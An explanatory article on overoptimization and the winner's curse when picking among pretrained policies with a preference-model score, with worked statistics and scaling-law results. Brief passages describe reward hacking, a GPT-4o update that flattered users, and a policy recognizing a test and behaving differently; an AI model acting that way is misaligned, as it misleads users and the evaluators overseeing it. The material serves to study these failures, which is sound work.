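# Overoptimization when choosing among a fixed family of pretrained policies

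## The choice, the score and what can go wrong

In machine learning, overoptimization is the loss of real quality that comes from selecting or training a system too hard on an imperfect measure of quality. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It can arise even when the only decision is which existing system to use.

Suppose a company has 100 pretrained customer-support assistants and wants to deploy one. Having people judge all of them at length would cost too much, so the company collects tens of thousands of pairwise comparisons. In each, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The company trains a preference model to predict those marks. Each assistant then answers the same 400 questions, the model scores every answer, and the company deploys the assistant with the highest average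 score. That assistant may be very good, or it may be a middling one whose answers the model overrates, and the company can't tell which from the average alone.

Each assistant is a policy, a trained system that maps situations or prompts to actions or responses. The 100 together are the policy family. The true value of a policy or a response is how good it is by the preferences that matter. The company cannot observe true value directly, but it can observe the proxy score, which is the preference model's estimate of it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes both as averages over prompts, with J(π) for the true value of policy π's responses and Ĵ(π) for their proxy score. A further step of selection or training overoptimizes if it raises Ĵ and lowers J. Raising Ĵ while leaving J flat is the milder form of overoptimization.

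The family can be a continuum rather than a list, with one policy for each value of a latent code z. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) uses networks that control simulated bodies and take z as an extra input. Pretraining makes each policy π_z roughly optimal for the reward φ(s)ᵀz, where φ(s) is a learned vector of features of the state s. The code has a few hundred components, while the policy network has millions of weights. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), the code represents a user's tastes, and the system infers it from a handful of comparisons that the user has labelled.

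### From comparisons to a score

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time.

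Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from the annotators' choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as finding the score function that maximizes the average, over all comparisons, of log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser). Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights in small steps. If the current model scores a winning answer at 0.2 and the losing one at 0.5, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 43%, and the next step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with near certainty barely change the weights.

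The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change the likelihood either. Two policies' average scores are therefore comparable only if both policies answered the same prompts.

The fitted score also picks up features that correlated with winning in the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators' chosen responses are disproportionately long, which is enough for a reward model to learn length as a proxy for quality. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured several such errors directly. They rewrote answers to exaggerate a single feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and collected three human judgments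 on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' choices disagreed with the majority human judgment in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was above 50% on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% on list formatting, which people also liked. The pairs are deliberately hard, so 39.4% does not estimate the error rate on ordinary answers. Across the five features, more of the feature went with slightly lower human preference (a correlation of −0.12) but clearly higher reward-model scores (+0.36).

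Preference data favor flattery less than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred responses in three datasets are only somewhat more validating on average, that ties are common, and that the largest margins often occur where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A scorer trained on such data may learn to favor agreement slightly and inconsistently. Whether that does harm depends on which policies are available to choose from.

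A reward model's accuracy is not enough to predict how well optimizing against it will work. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. Higher accuracy on held-out comparisons went with better results after optimization, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when they used the reward models to select responses and 0.61 when they used them to train the policy. But reward models of similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different true value.

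### Choosing a response and choosing a policy

Best-of-n means drawing n candidates, scoring each and keeping the highest. The phrase covers two procedures that fail differently.

In the first, one policy already in service produces n responses to each prompt, and the scorer picks one. Wahi gives a toy case small enough to compute exactly, with five possible responses. The common ones are mediocre, a less common one is excellent (true value 0.90), and two rare ones are poor but have the highest proxy scores. With n = 1, the average true value is 0.31. With n = 10, it rises to 0.67, because the excellent response now turns up often and the scorer usually picks it. With n = 100, the rare poor responses also turn up often, and the scorer picks them over the excellent one. The average proxy score climbs to 0.95 while the average true value drops to 0.29, lower than with no selection.

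The company in the opening example instead averages each policy's scores over many prompts, picks one policy, and uses it for every future prompt. The scorer's error on policy i's answer to prompt j can be written as b_i + e_ij. The first part, b_i, is the error the scorer makes about the policy's habits, such as always writing at length or always agreeing. The second, e_ij, is particular to the prompt. If the prompt-level errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.05 over 400 prompts and 0.005 over 40,000. Averaging doesn't reduce b_i, so an error of 0.3 in favour of a long-winded policy stays at 0.3 however many prompts are used.

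A constant habit matters less when choosing among responses from one policy. If the policy flatters the user in every response, all n candidates get the same bonus, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. When choosing among policies, the bonuses can differ and change the ranking, and with enough prompts they are the only scoring error left.

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, shows how large this effect can be. A GPT-4 Turbo judge estimates the probability that a model's answer beats a baseline's, and the model's score is the average over 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the same model with three prompts. It scored 22.9% when asked to be concise, 50.0% with the standard prompt, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Some of that spread could be real, since a detailed answer may be better. But when they used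 a regression to estimate each score at equal length, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction can also eliminate a lead. A version of Claude 2.1 with the detailed prompt scored 24.4%, against 15.8% for an older GPT-4 with the standard prompt, but at equal length their scores were 30.3% and 30.2%.

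A similar check failed to catch flattery in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the candidate had done well in offline evaluations and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the aggregate numbers and released the update, then began rolling it back three days after completing the release. The case involved training as well as selection, because the update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. But the final approval was a decision about one policy based on averaged scores, and more test prompts of the same kind would probably not have changed it.

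### Three methods and a measure of distance

Best-of-n does not change any weights and can only return something the starting distribution already produces. The number of candidates, whether responses or whole policies, determines how strongly it optimizes.

Latent search keeps the policy network frozen and changes only the code z, usually in small steps that raise the score. It can reach policies that nobody has listed or looked at, but all of them still belong to the family.

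Gradient fine-tuning changes the policy's weights to raise the score, often with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. It can produce a policy outside the original family.

The usual yardstick for "far" is the KL divergence. For a starting distribution p and a new distribution q over responses,

KL(q‖p) = sum over responses y of q(y) log(q(y) / p(y)),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take three possible responses, each with probability 1/3 at the start. Shifting to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 costs 0.280 nats. Shifting to 0.333, 0.400 and 0.267 costs only 0.013.

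Wahi uses these two shifts to show that moving further from the starting distribution doesn't necessarily cause more overestimation. Suppose all three responses are worth 0, but the scorer gives the second a 1 and the others 0. The starting distribution then has an average overestimate of 0.33. The larger shift moves probability away from the overrated response and lowers the average overestimate to 0.15, while the small shift moves probability towards it and raises the average to 0.40. However, KL does limit the increase. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, a shift of KL nats can add at most M√(KL/2) to the average overestimate. For the small shift, that limit is 0.08 and the actual increase is 0.07.

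For best-of-n, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n when no two candidates tie, as OpenAI explains in a post on the mathematics of the method. That is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. Best-of-100 is close to accepting only responses from the top 1% of a distribution, which gives a distance of log 100, or 4.6 nats. A choice among 100 finished policies has a similar limit. On any one prompt, the distance between the chosen policy and a baseline that picks one of the 100 at random for each prompt is at most log 100, and it is almost zero if the 100 policies behave almost alike.

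### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can diverge from a goal into four types. These often occur together but call for different remedies.

In the regressional kind, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Assistant 37 comes first among the 100 partly because the scorer happened to overrate its answers to these 400 questions, so its true value will probably fall short of its score, and by more in a larger family. This effect, called the winner's curse, is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but under mild conditions it is harmless to the choice itself. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed, the top scorer still has the highest expected true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) surveys later attempts to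 formalize the law, which show that the outcome depends on how thick the error's tail is compared with the goal's.

The extremal kind occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose the annotators compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were better within that range. One assistant in the family answers every question with 1,500 words. The scorer extends the trend and ranks that assistant first, though customers would dislike its answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attribute the falls in true value they measured mainly to this kind. They measured true value with a gold reward model, a large model standing in for human preferences.

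Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length predicts quality without producing it. If the company notices that long-winded assistants score well and adds "answer in as much detail as possible" to its preferred assistant's prompt, the score rises but the answers become no more informative. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any selection on a feature that merely correlates with quality. Manheim and Garrabrant would count that as a worse case of regressional or extremal Goodhart. On their stricter reading, choosing among unaltered policies cannot produce a causal effect, and the risk begins when someone edits a policy to raise its score.

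The adversarial kind needs a second party with its own goals. If outside suppliers submitted some of the 100 assistants and knew which preference model would judge them, a supplier could tune its entry to that model's weaknesses. There are hints of this on public leaderboards. When Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length, open-source models trained on human feedback lost the most rank, which fits the idea that their developers had, knowingly or not, exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. The policy itself could also be the second party, if it can recognize a test and behave differently in it. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for that and warned that the trends they measured might break down with stronger models.

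## How much a larger family inflates the winner's score

A company that picks the highest-scoring of 100 assistants should usually expect the score to overstate the winner's true value by more than if it had picked from 10. How much more depends on what the company can assume about the errors in the scores. Let J_i be the true value of policy i and Ĵ_i its score, so the error is u_i = Ĵ_i − J_i. If policy w has the highest score, its inflation is u_w. Its loss is the gap between its true value and that of the best policy in the family. If every score is 5 points too high, the winner's inflation is 5 but its loss is zero, because the ranking is still right.

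*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) traces the effect from auctions to management research and decision analysis. In auctions, the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Management researchers called the effect postdecision surprise, and decision analysts called it the optimizer's curse.

The winner's score can be inflated even if the scorer is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let w be the winner, b the policy with the highest true value, and u a policy's score minus its true value. The winner's score is at least as high as b's, and its true value is no higher than b's, so u_w ≥ u_b. If the scorer is right on average about each policy, u_b averages zero, so u_w averages zero or more. The proof holds for any number of policies, any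 shape of error and any correlation between errors, though these factors determine how large the inflation is.

### Three assumptions about the error

Suppose the scorer never misjudges any policy by more than ε in either direction. Then

J_w ≥ Ĵ_w − ε ≥ Ĵ_b − ε ≥ J_b − 2ε.

The middle step holds because w has the highest score. For any N, the inflation is at most ε and the loss is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.3, the company loses at most 0.6. Two policies are enough to reach that limit, if the scorer overrates the worse one by 0.3 and underrates the better one by 0.3.

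Family size is absent from this result only because ε must be at least as large as the worst error in the family. If 99 assistants write answers of ordinary length, ε might be 0.1. Adding one that always writes 1,500 words could raise it to 0.8. The guarantee is also hard to use because finding ε requires checking the scorer on every policy, and a developer who could do that would not need the scorer.

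A more common assumption is that the errors are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If all the policies are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the largest error, and its expected inflation is σ·m(N), where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws:

m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the N policies can come first. A policy with error x does so when the other N − 1 errors all fall below x, which has probability Φ(x)^(N−1).

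The integral has no simple closed form, but its growth rate can be estimated. The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds a large value t is roughly e^(−t²/2), so among N draws about N·e^(−t²/2) exceed t. The maximum lies roughly where that number falls to one, at t = √(2 log N). The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values up to N = 200, including 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. Evaluating the integral at N = 1,000 gives 3.24. Inflation therefore rises by 1.54 standard deviations as the family grows from 1 to 10 policies, by 0.97 from 10 to 100, and by 0.73 from 100 to 1,000.

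The square-root formula grows at the right rate but is too high for any realistic family. For N = 100 it gives 3.03, which is about a fifth too high. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend against using it unless N is enormous. They propose instead using the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/N. For N = 10,000 this gives 3.86, close to the exact 3.85, while the square-root formula gives 4.29.

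The weakest of the three assumptions limits only the average squared error over the family, to at most ε². The squared errors then sum to at most Nε², so the scorer could be perfect on N − 1 policies and overestimate the remaining one by ε√N. If the squared error is instead split equally between overestimating one policy and underestimating the best one, the loss can reach ε√(2N).

The table compares the inflation under the three assumptions when the typical error is 0.1. The Gaussian column shows the average inflation for equally good policies, and the other two columns show worst cases.

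| Family size | Every error at most 0.1 | Independent Gaussian errors, standard deviation 0.1 | Root-mean-square error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 10.00 |

If true values and scores both lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so the last column is uninformative from N = 100 onward. In a family that large, a worthless winner is consistent with the average squared error.

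Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this rate can actually occur. They study best-of-n sampling of responses, with the squared error averaged over the base model's responses. Their upper limit on the loss contains the term √(N·ε²) and another that depends on coverage, and they construct cases in which the loss is that large, up to logarithmic factors. In a simplified version, one bad response has a probability of 1/N and an error of ε√N. It adds only (1/N)·Nε² = ε² to the average squared error, but it appears at least once in N draws about 63% of the time, and the scorer may well pick it when it does.

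The result means that a good average error does not rule out a loss of order √N at the N someone happens to use. It does not mean that any particular scorer gets steadily worse at that rate, because the response that causes the loss differs for each N. This matters because developers usually have only an average. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is an average over ordinary answers, and one badly overrated policy out of 1,000 would barely change it.

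### The Gaussian case worked through

Real policies differ in quality, so a high score partly reflects true quality. If the true values and the errors are all independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. For N = 100, the winner's expected score is then 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55.

To see how much of that is real, consider a policy that scores 2. It could have a true value of 2 and no error, or a true value of 0 and an error of 2, but the likeliest split is 1 and 1, because two moderate draws are more probable than one large draw and one average one. In general, for normal J and u, the expected true value given a score s is

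E[J | Ĵ = s] = E[J] + (s − E[J] − E[u]) · Var(J) / (Var(J) + Var(u)).

Gao and colleagues prove this shrinkage formula and show that it also holds approximately for non-normal error that stays within a very narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value, which is one half here. The formula applies to the winner as well as to any other policy because, when policies are independent, the other scores carry no information about the winner's true value. The winner among 100 therefore has an expected true value of 1.77, half its score.

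| Policies scored | Error variance | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Inflation | True value of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.51 |

Going from 10 policies to 1,000 doubles both the inflation and the winner's true value. The gap between the winner's true value and that of the best available policy grows from 0.45 to 0.95. But the winner's true value is still 71% of the best policy's, whatever the family size, because the correlation between score and true value is 0.71.

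The last row uses a better scorer, with a quarter of the error variance and therefore half the typical error. This lowers the inflation from 1.77 to 0.56 and raises the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.24. With the original scorer, the company would need a family of nearly 800 policies to reach the same true value.

In this model, a larger family raises the winner's expected score. The expected true value is a fixed fraction of the score, so it rises too. The company should therefore still pick the top scorer, though it should trust the winner's score less as the family grows. Gaussian noise alone cannot explain the falls in true value that Gao and colleagues measured.

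### When true value does fall

The model relies on every policy having the same error variance. Suppose the scorer is less reliable on unusual policies, and an unusual policy scores 3 with an error variance of 1 while an ordinary one scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The shrinkage formula gives them expected true values of 1.5 and 1.6, so the higher-scoring policy is the worse choice. Adding unusual policies to the family makes it more likely that one of them will come first.

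Thick tails in the error are worse. If the true values are still standard normal but the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with so much probability in its tails that it has no mean, a moderately high score still predicts an above-average true value. A policy that scores 2 has an expected true value of 0.72. The expected true value then falls to about 0.20 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 50. A score of 50 almost certainly comes from an enormous error, so it gives almost no information about the policy's true value.

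Such scores come up more often in larger families. The Cauchy formula that DasGupta and colleagues derive gives a median largest error of about 5 for N = 10, 46 for N = 100 and 459 for N = 1,000, while the best true value among 1,000 policies is only about 3.2. The second-largest error is typically about half the largest, so differences in true value are too small to change the order, and the winner is nearly always the policy with the largest error. Its expected true value is close to 0, the same as for a policy picked at random. As N grows from 1, the winner's true value rises at first and then falls back to the family average.

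Real scorers are probably not quite as bad as the Cauchy example. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the prompt-level errors, and a score such as a win rate cannot go above 100%. But errors about habits remain, and these may depend on true value, unlike the errors in the Cauchy example.

Suppose that 1 policy in 100 has an extreme habit, such as the 1,500-word answers, which gives it a true value of −2 and a score of 5. The scorer makes no error at all about the other policies, whose true values are standard normal. If the family happens to contain an extreme policy, that policy wins, since ordinary ones almost never reach 5. The expected true value of the winner is then

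0.99^N · m(N) − 2 · (1 − 0.99^N).

The scorer is right about 99% of policies at every family size, but the winner's expected true value peaks at 1.22 with 13 policies and then falls. With 100 policies, the chance of including at least one extreme policy is 63%, and the winner's expected true value is −0.35, worse than a random pick. With 1,000 policies, it is −2.00.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a comparable failure in a realistic setting. Several countries have used algorithms to assign refugees to cities where a model predicts they will find work. Bastani and colleagues simulated data that closely resembled this setting, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. A published method for choosing assignments and estimating their benefit still put the employment gain at around 60%, in line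 with the 22–75% in earlier work on real data. The candidates were all the possible ways of assigning people to cities, a far larger family than any list of assistants.

The error can come from two sources. A model may be too simple to fit the real relationship, or regularization, which guards against overfitting, may pull its predictions towards zero where data are sparse. Either bias can be small on past data but large on the decisions that an optimizer prefers. Unlike random noise, these biases can remain even when a second model trained on separate data is used to check the first, because both models can make the same mistake.

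In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case, in which an agent knows its environment and chooses, from all possible policies, the one that maximizes a fixed proxy for its designer's goals. Under their conditions, the outcome is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those goals. Random or simple behaviour is safe in the same environment, because reaching an extreme outcome takes competence. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results. Their agent optimizes far harder than anyone choosing from a list can, and a fixed family of limited policies may contain none capable of causing such a catastrophe. That protection depends on the policies' limited capability, so it would weaken as developers add more capable ones.

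### The log N ceiling

The Gaussian calculation assumed independent errors and a particular pattern of true values. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a bound that requires neither assumption. They write about an analyst who looks at many results and reports one, but the argument applies directly to choosing among policies.

Imagine retraining the preference model many times, each time on a fresh set of comparisons. Each policy's score varies from run to run around its own long-run average. Let S be the list of all N scores in a run and T the policy that wins. Let σ measure the variation, in the sense that its tails are no thicker than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its own long-run average is, on average, at most

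σ √(2 I(T; S)).

I(T; S) is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, which measures in nats how much the one reveals about the other. If the company settles on a policy before scoring anything, the mutual information is zero and so is the bias. If it always takes the top scorer, the scores fully determine the choice, and the mutual information equals the entropy of T,

H(T) = −sum over policies i of p_i log p_i,

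where p_i is the fraction of runs that policy i wins. The entropy of a choice among N options is never more than log N, and it reaches log N only when all of them are equally likely to win. So the bias is at most σ√(2 log N), whether or not the errors are correlated. For 100 policies, the ceiling is 4.6 nats of information and 3.03σ of bias. Doubling the family adds at most 0.69 nats. Independent Gaussian scores with equal averages come ever closer to the limit as N grows, so nobody can improve the bound in general.

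When one policy stands out, it wins most runs, and the entropy and the bias are both lower. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart, each estimated with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. With Δ = 0, the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the top scorer is the best option a third of the time. With Δ = 1, the disappointment falls to 0.54 and the top scorer is the best option 73% of the time, and with Δ = 3, these become 0.07 and 98%. Their original 2006 paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 at Δ = 1 because of a mistake in the simulation. Wider gaps between options therefore reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than that paper suggested.

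A developer can estimate the entropy by retraining the scorer on resampled comparisons and counting how often each policy wins. Suppose one of the 100 assistants wins 90% of the runs and the other 99 share the rest equally. The entropy is then 0.78 nats, and the bound drops from 3.03σ to 1.25σ, about what it would be for two evenly matched policies.

But the bound covers only the part of the error that changes from run to run. If every retrained scorer overrates the long-winded assistant by the same amount, that assistant may win every time. The entropy is then zero, and the bound correctly puts the assistant's score close to its long-run average, but that average is too high. Stable rankings are therefore evidence against random noise, but they don't show that the company's scorer is right. The same applies when one policy has all the squared error and its score is ε√N too high. The choice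 among N policies still carries at most log N nats, but an error of that size that persists across runs can inflate the winner's score even when the choice carries zero nats.

### Correlated policies and the effective family size

The policies in a family are rarely independent. Developers often make them by fine-tuning one base model in several ways or saving it at several points in training, so the scorer tends to make similar errors about all of them.

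Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler that shows the effect with two equally good options. The estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and the option with the higher estimate is chosen. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the estimates are always tied and the average inflation is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high and the inflation is 1.

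If the errors are normal and every pair has the same correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part common to the whole family and a part specific to the policy. The common part does not affect the ranking. The specific part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), so among equally good policies the expected inflation is σ√(1 − ρ)·m(N). With 100 policies and ρ = 0.5, the inflation is 1.77σ, about the same as for 16 independent policies, so the effective family size is about 16. With ρ = 0.9, the effective size is less than 3. At ρ = 0.5, expanding the family from 100 to 1,000 policies raises the effective size only from about 16 to about 56.

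A lower effective size can be good or bad, depending on whether the policies have similar errors or similar true values. Suppose there are 100 policies, and their true values and errors each have variance 1, as before. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the true values are independent, the winner's expected score is 2.75, of which 2.29 is true value. If instead the true values have a correlation of 0.8 and the errors are independent, the expected score is still 2.75, but only 0.46 of it is true value. The company would see the same spread of scores in both cases.

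The second case might arise with 100 versions of a single model that differ mainly in tone and formatting. They would be about equally useful, but their scores would differ because of the scorer's bias toward certain styles. The AlpacaEval experiment suggests this, since changing only the prompt changed one model's score substantially.

### Scoring only part of the family

Family size limits how many policies can be scored, and search strength is how many actually are. If the company owns 1,000 policies but scores only k of them, picked at random, the winner's expected score depends on m(k). In the worked example, scoring 10 of the 1,000 gives an expected score of 2.18 and a true value of 1.09, the same as for a family of 10. Scoring 100 gives 3.55 and 1.77, and scoring all 1,000 gives 4.58 and 2.29.

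Once the company has scored all N policies, the pressure stops rising because there are no others to find. Testing the same policies on more questions reduces the prompt-level noise and so lowers the inflation. This limit is the main reason choosing from a list is safer than drawing more responses or taking more training steps, neither of which has the same limit. It doesn't make the winner at k = N a good policy, though. In the example with extreme policies, the problem began long before the company could have scored all 1,000.

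The company can also score every policy and select less strictly. If it ranks N policies and picks at random from the top m, Russo and Zou's bound becomes σ√(2 log(N/m)). A random pick from the top 10 of 1,000 therefore has the same bound as the best of 100. Policies removed by a filter unrelated to the scorer's errors don't count towards N. If the company first discards 900 of 1,000 policies because they cost too much to run, and price is unrelated to how the scorer misjudges them, it is choosing among 100. But if the scorer overrates length, discarding the 900 policies with the shortest answers would favor the ones it overrates, so the discarded policies would still count.

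The count should include every option the company might have chosen, even if it never wrote them all down. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who has data on 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. After looking at some plots, he settles on one measure and reports the gene that correlates with it best, but he was choosing among 6,000 results. Similarly, a company that tries three system prompts on each of 100 assistants has 300 policies. If it scores each assistant on five sets of questions and keeps only the best result for each, it adds no policies but selects for luck an extra time. Averaging the five results would have reduced the noise instead.

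## How many candidates to score

Scoring more candidates raises the chance of finding a good policy or response, but also the chance of finding one that the scorer badly overrates. The best number to score, n, is the point beyond which the added risk outweighs the added benefit. Most evidence about where that point lies comes from best-of-n sampling of responses, because a researcher can easily draw thousands of responses from one language model, but hardly anyone has thousands of finished policies.

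### The best-of-n law

Measuring true value at large n is expensive if people have to judge the winners. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then ran best-of-n with each proxy and checked the winners' gold scores. Because the experiment defines the gold score as true value, it measures only how far the proxy departs from its labels. In real use, any gap between the labels and what people want adds to this error.

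The researchers plotted the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence log n − (n − 1)/n. The average gold score, measured from that of an unselected response, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that they fitted for each proxy. At small d the first term dominates and selection helps. The slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. At twice that distance the gain is gone. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 candidates. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, which is 16 nats or about 24 million candidates.

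Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted the results of best-of-n runs up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. That is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose the formula, though it comes from one set of models and prompts. The constant β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger proxies could score more candidates before overoptimization set in. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

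The curve shows averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, an answer about a tornado from 100, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The proxy score rose each time, while the gold score went from 0.48 to −0.34 and then to 0.55.

The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on held-out comparisons. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and making four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Beyond about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization,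 but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply such a formula for the peak. In their model there are many possible responses, whose true values are independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ is the spread of true values, whereas in the earlier bounds on inflation σ was the spread of the scores' errors.) Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which someone has chosen without knowing anything about the true values. A selection rule then uses the results to pick a response, and it may move at most K nats, on average, from a starting policy that ignores true value. Its expected gain over the starting policy is at most

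σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M. For K, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the chosen response's true value minus μ, for some positive number t. The starting policy chooses blindly, so the true value of its choice is an ordinary normal draw, and the logarithm comes to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

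gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Russo and Zou's bound on inflation has the same form, with the spread of the noise in the scores in place of the spread of true values. The number of nats therefore limits both how much selection can gain and how much random noise can inflate the winner's score.

The M labeled pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer, so its expected value stays at μ. Even someone who knew the true value of every compared response could do no better than choose the best of them, and the largest of 2pM normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

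Aouad and colleagues also show that a simple design comes close to the upper limit. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses once and ranks the responses by their share of wins. As K and M grow, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so this gain differs from the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, although averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

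If K is much smaller than log(pM), the developer leaves some of the possible gain unused. If K is much larger, the data are insufficient to support the extra selection. In the model, the gain then levels off under a rule that makes the best use of the comparisons. With a trained proxy, the gain can fall because of extremal Goodhart.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena user prompts and split them into pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 of these. For evaluation they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts, tried values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

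They then fitted the peaks with curves of the form a + b·f(M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √M, but √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well for this proxy. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M explained slightly more of the variance than √(log M), 95.4% against 95.1%. √(log M) fitted better for the two larger proxies, and with noiseless labels the difference was statistically significant.

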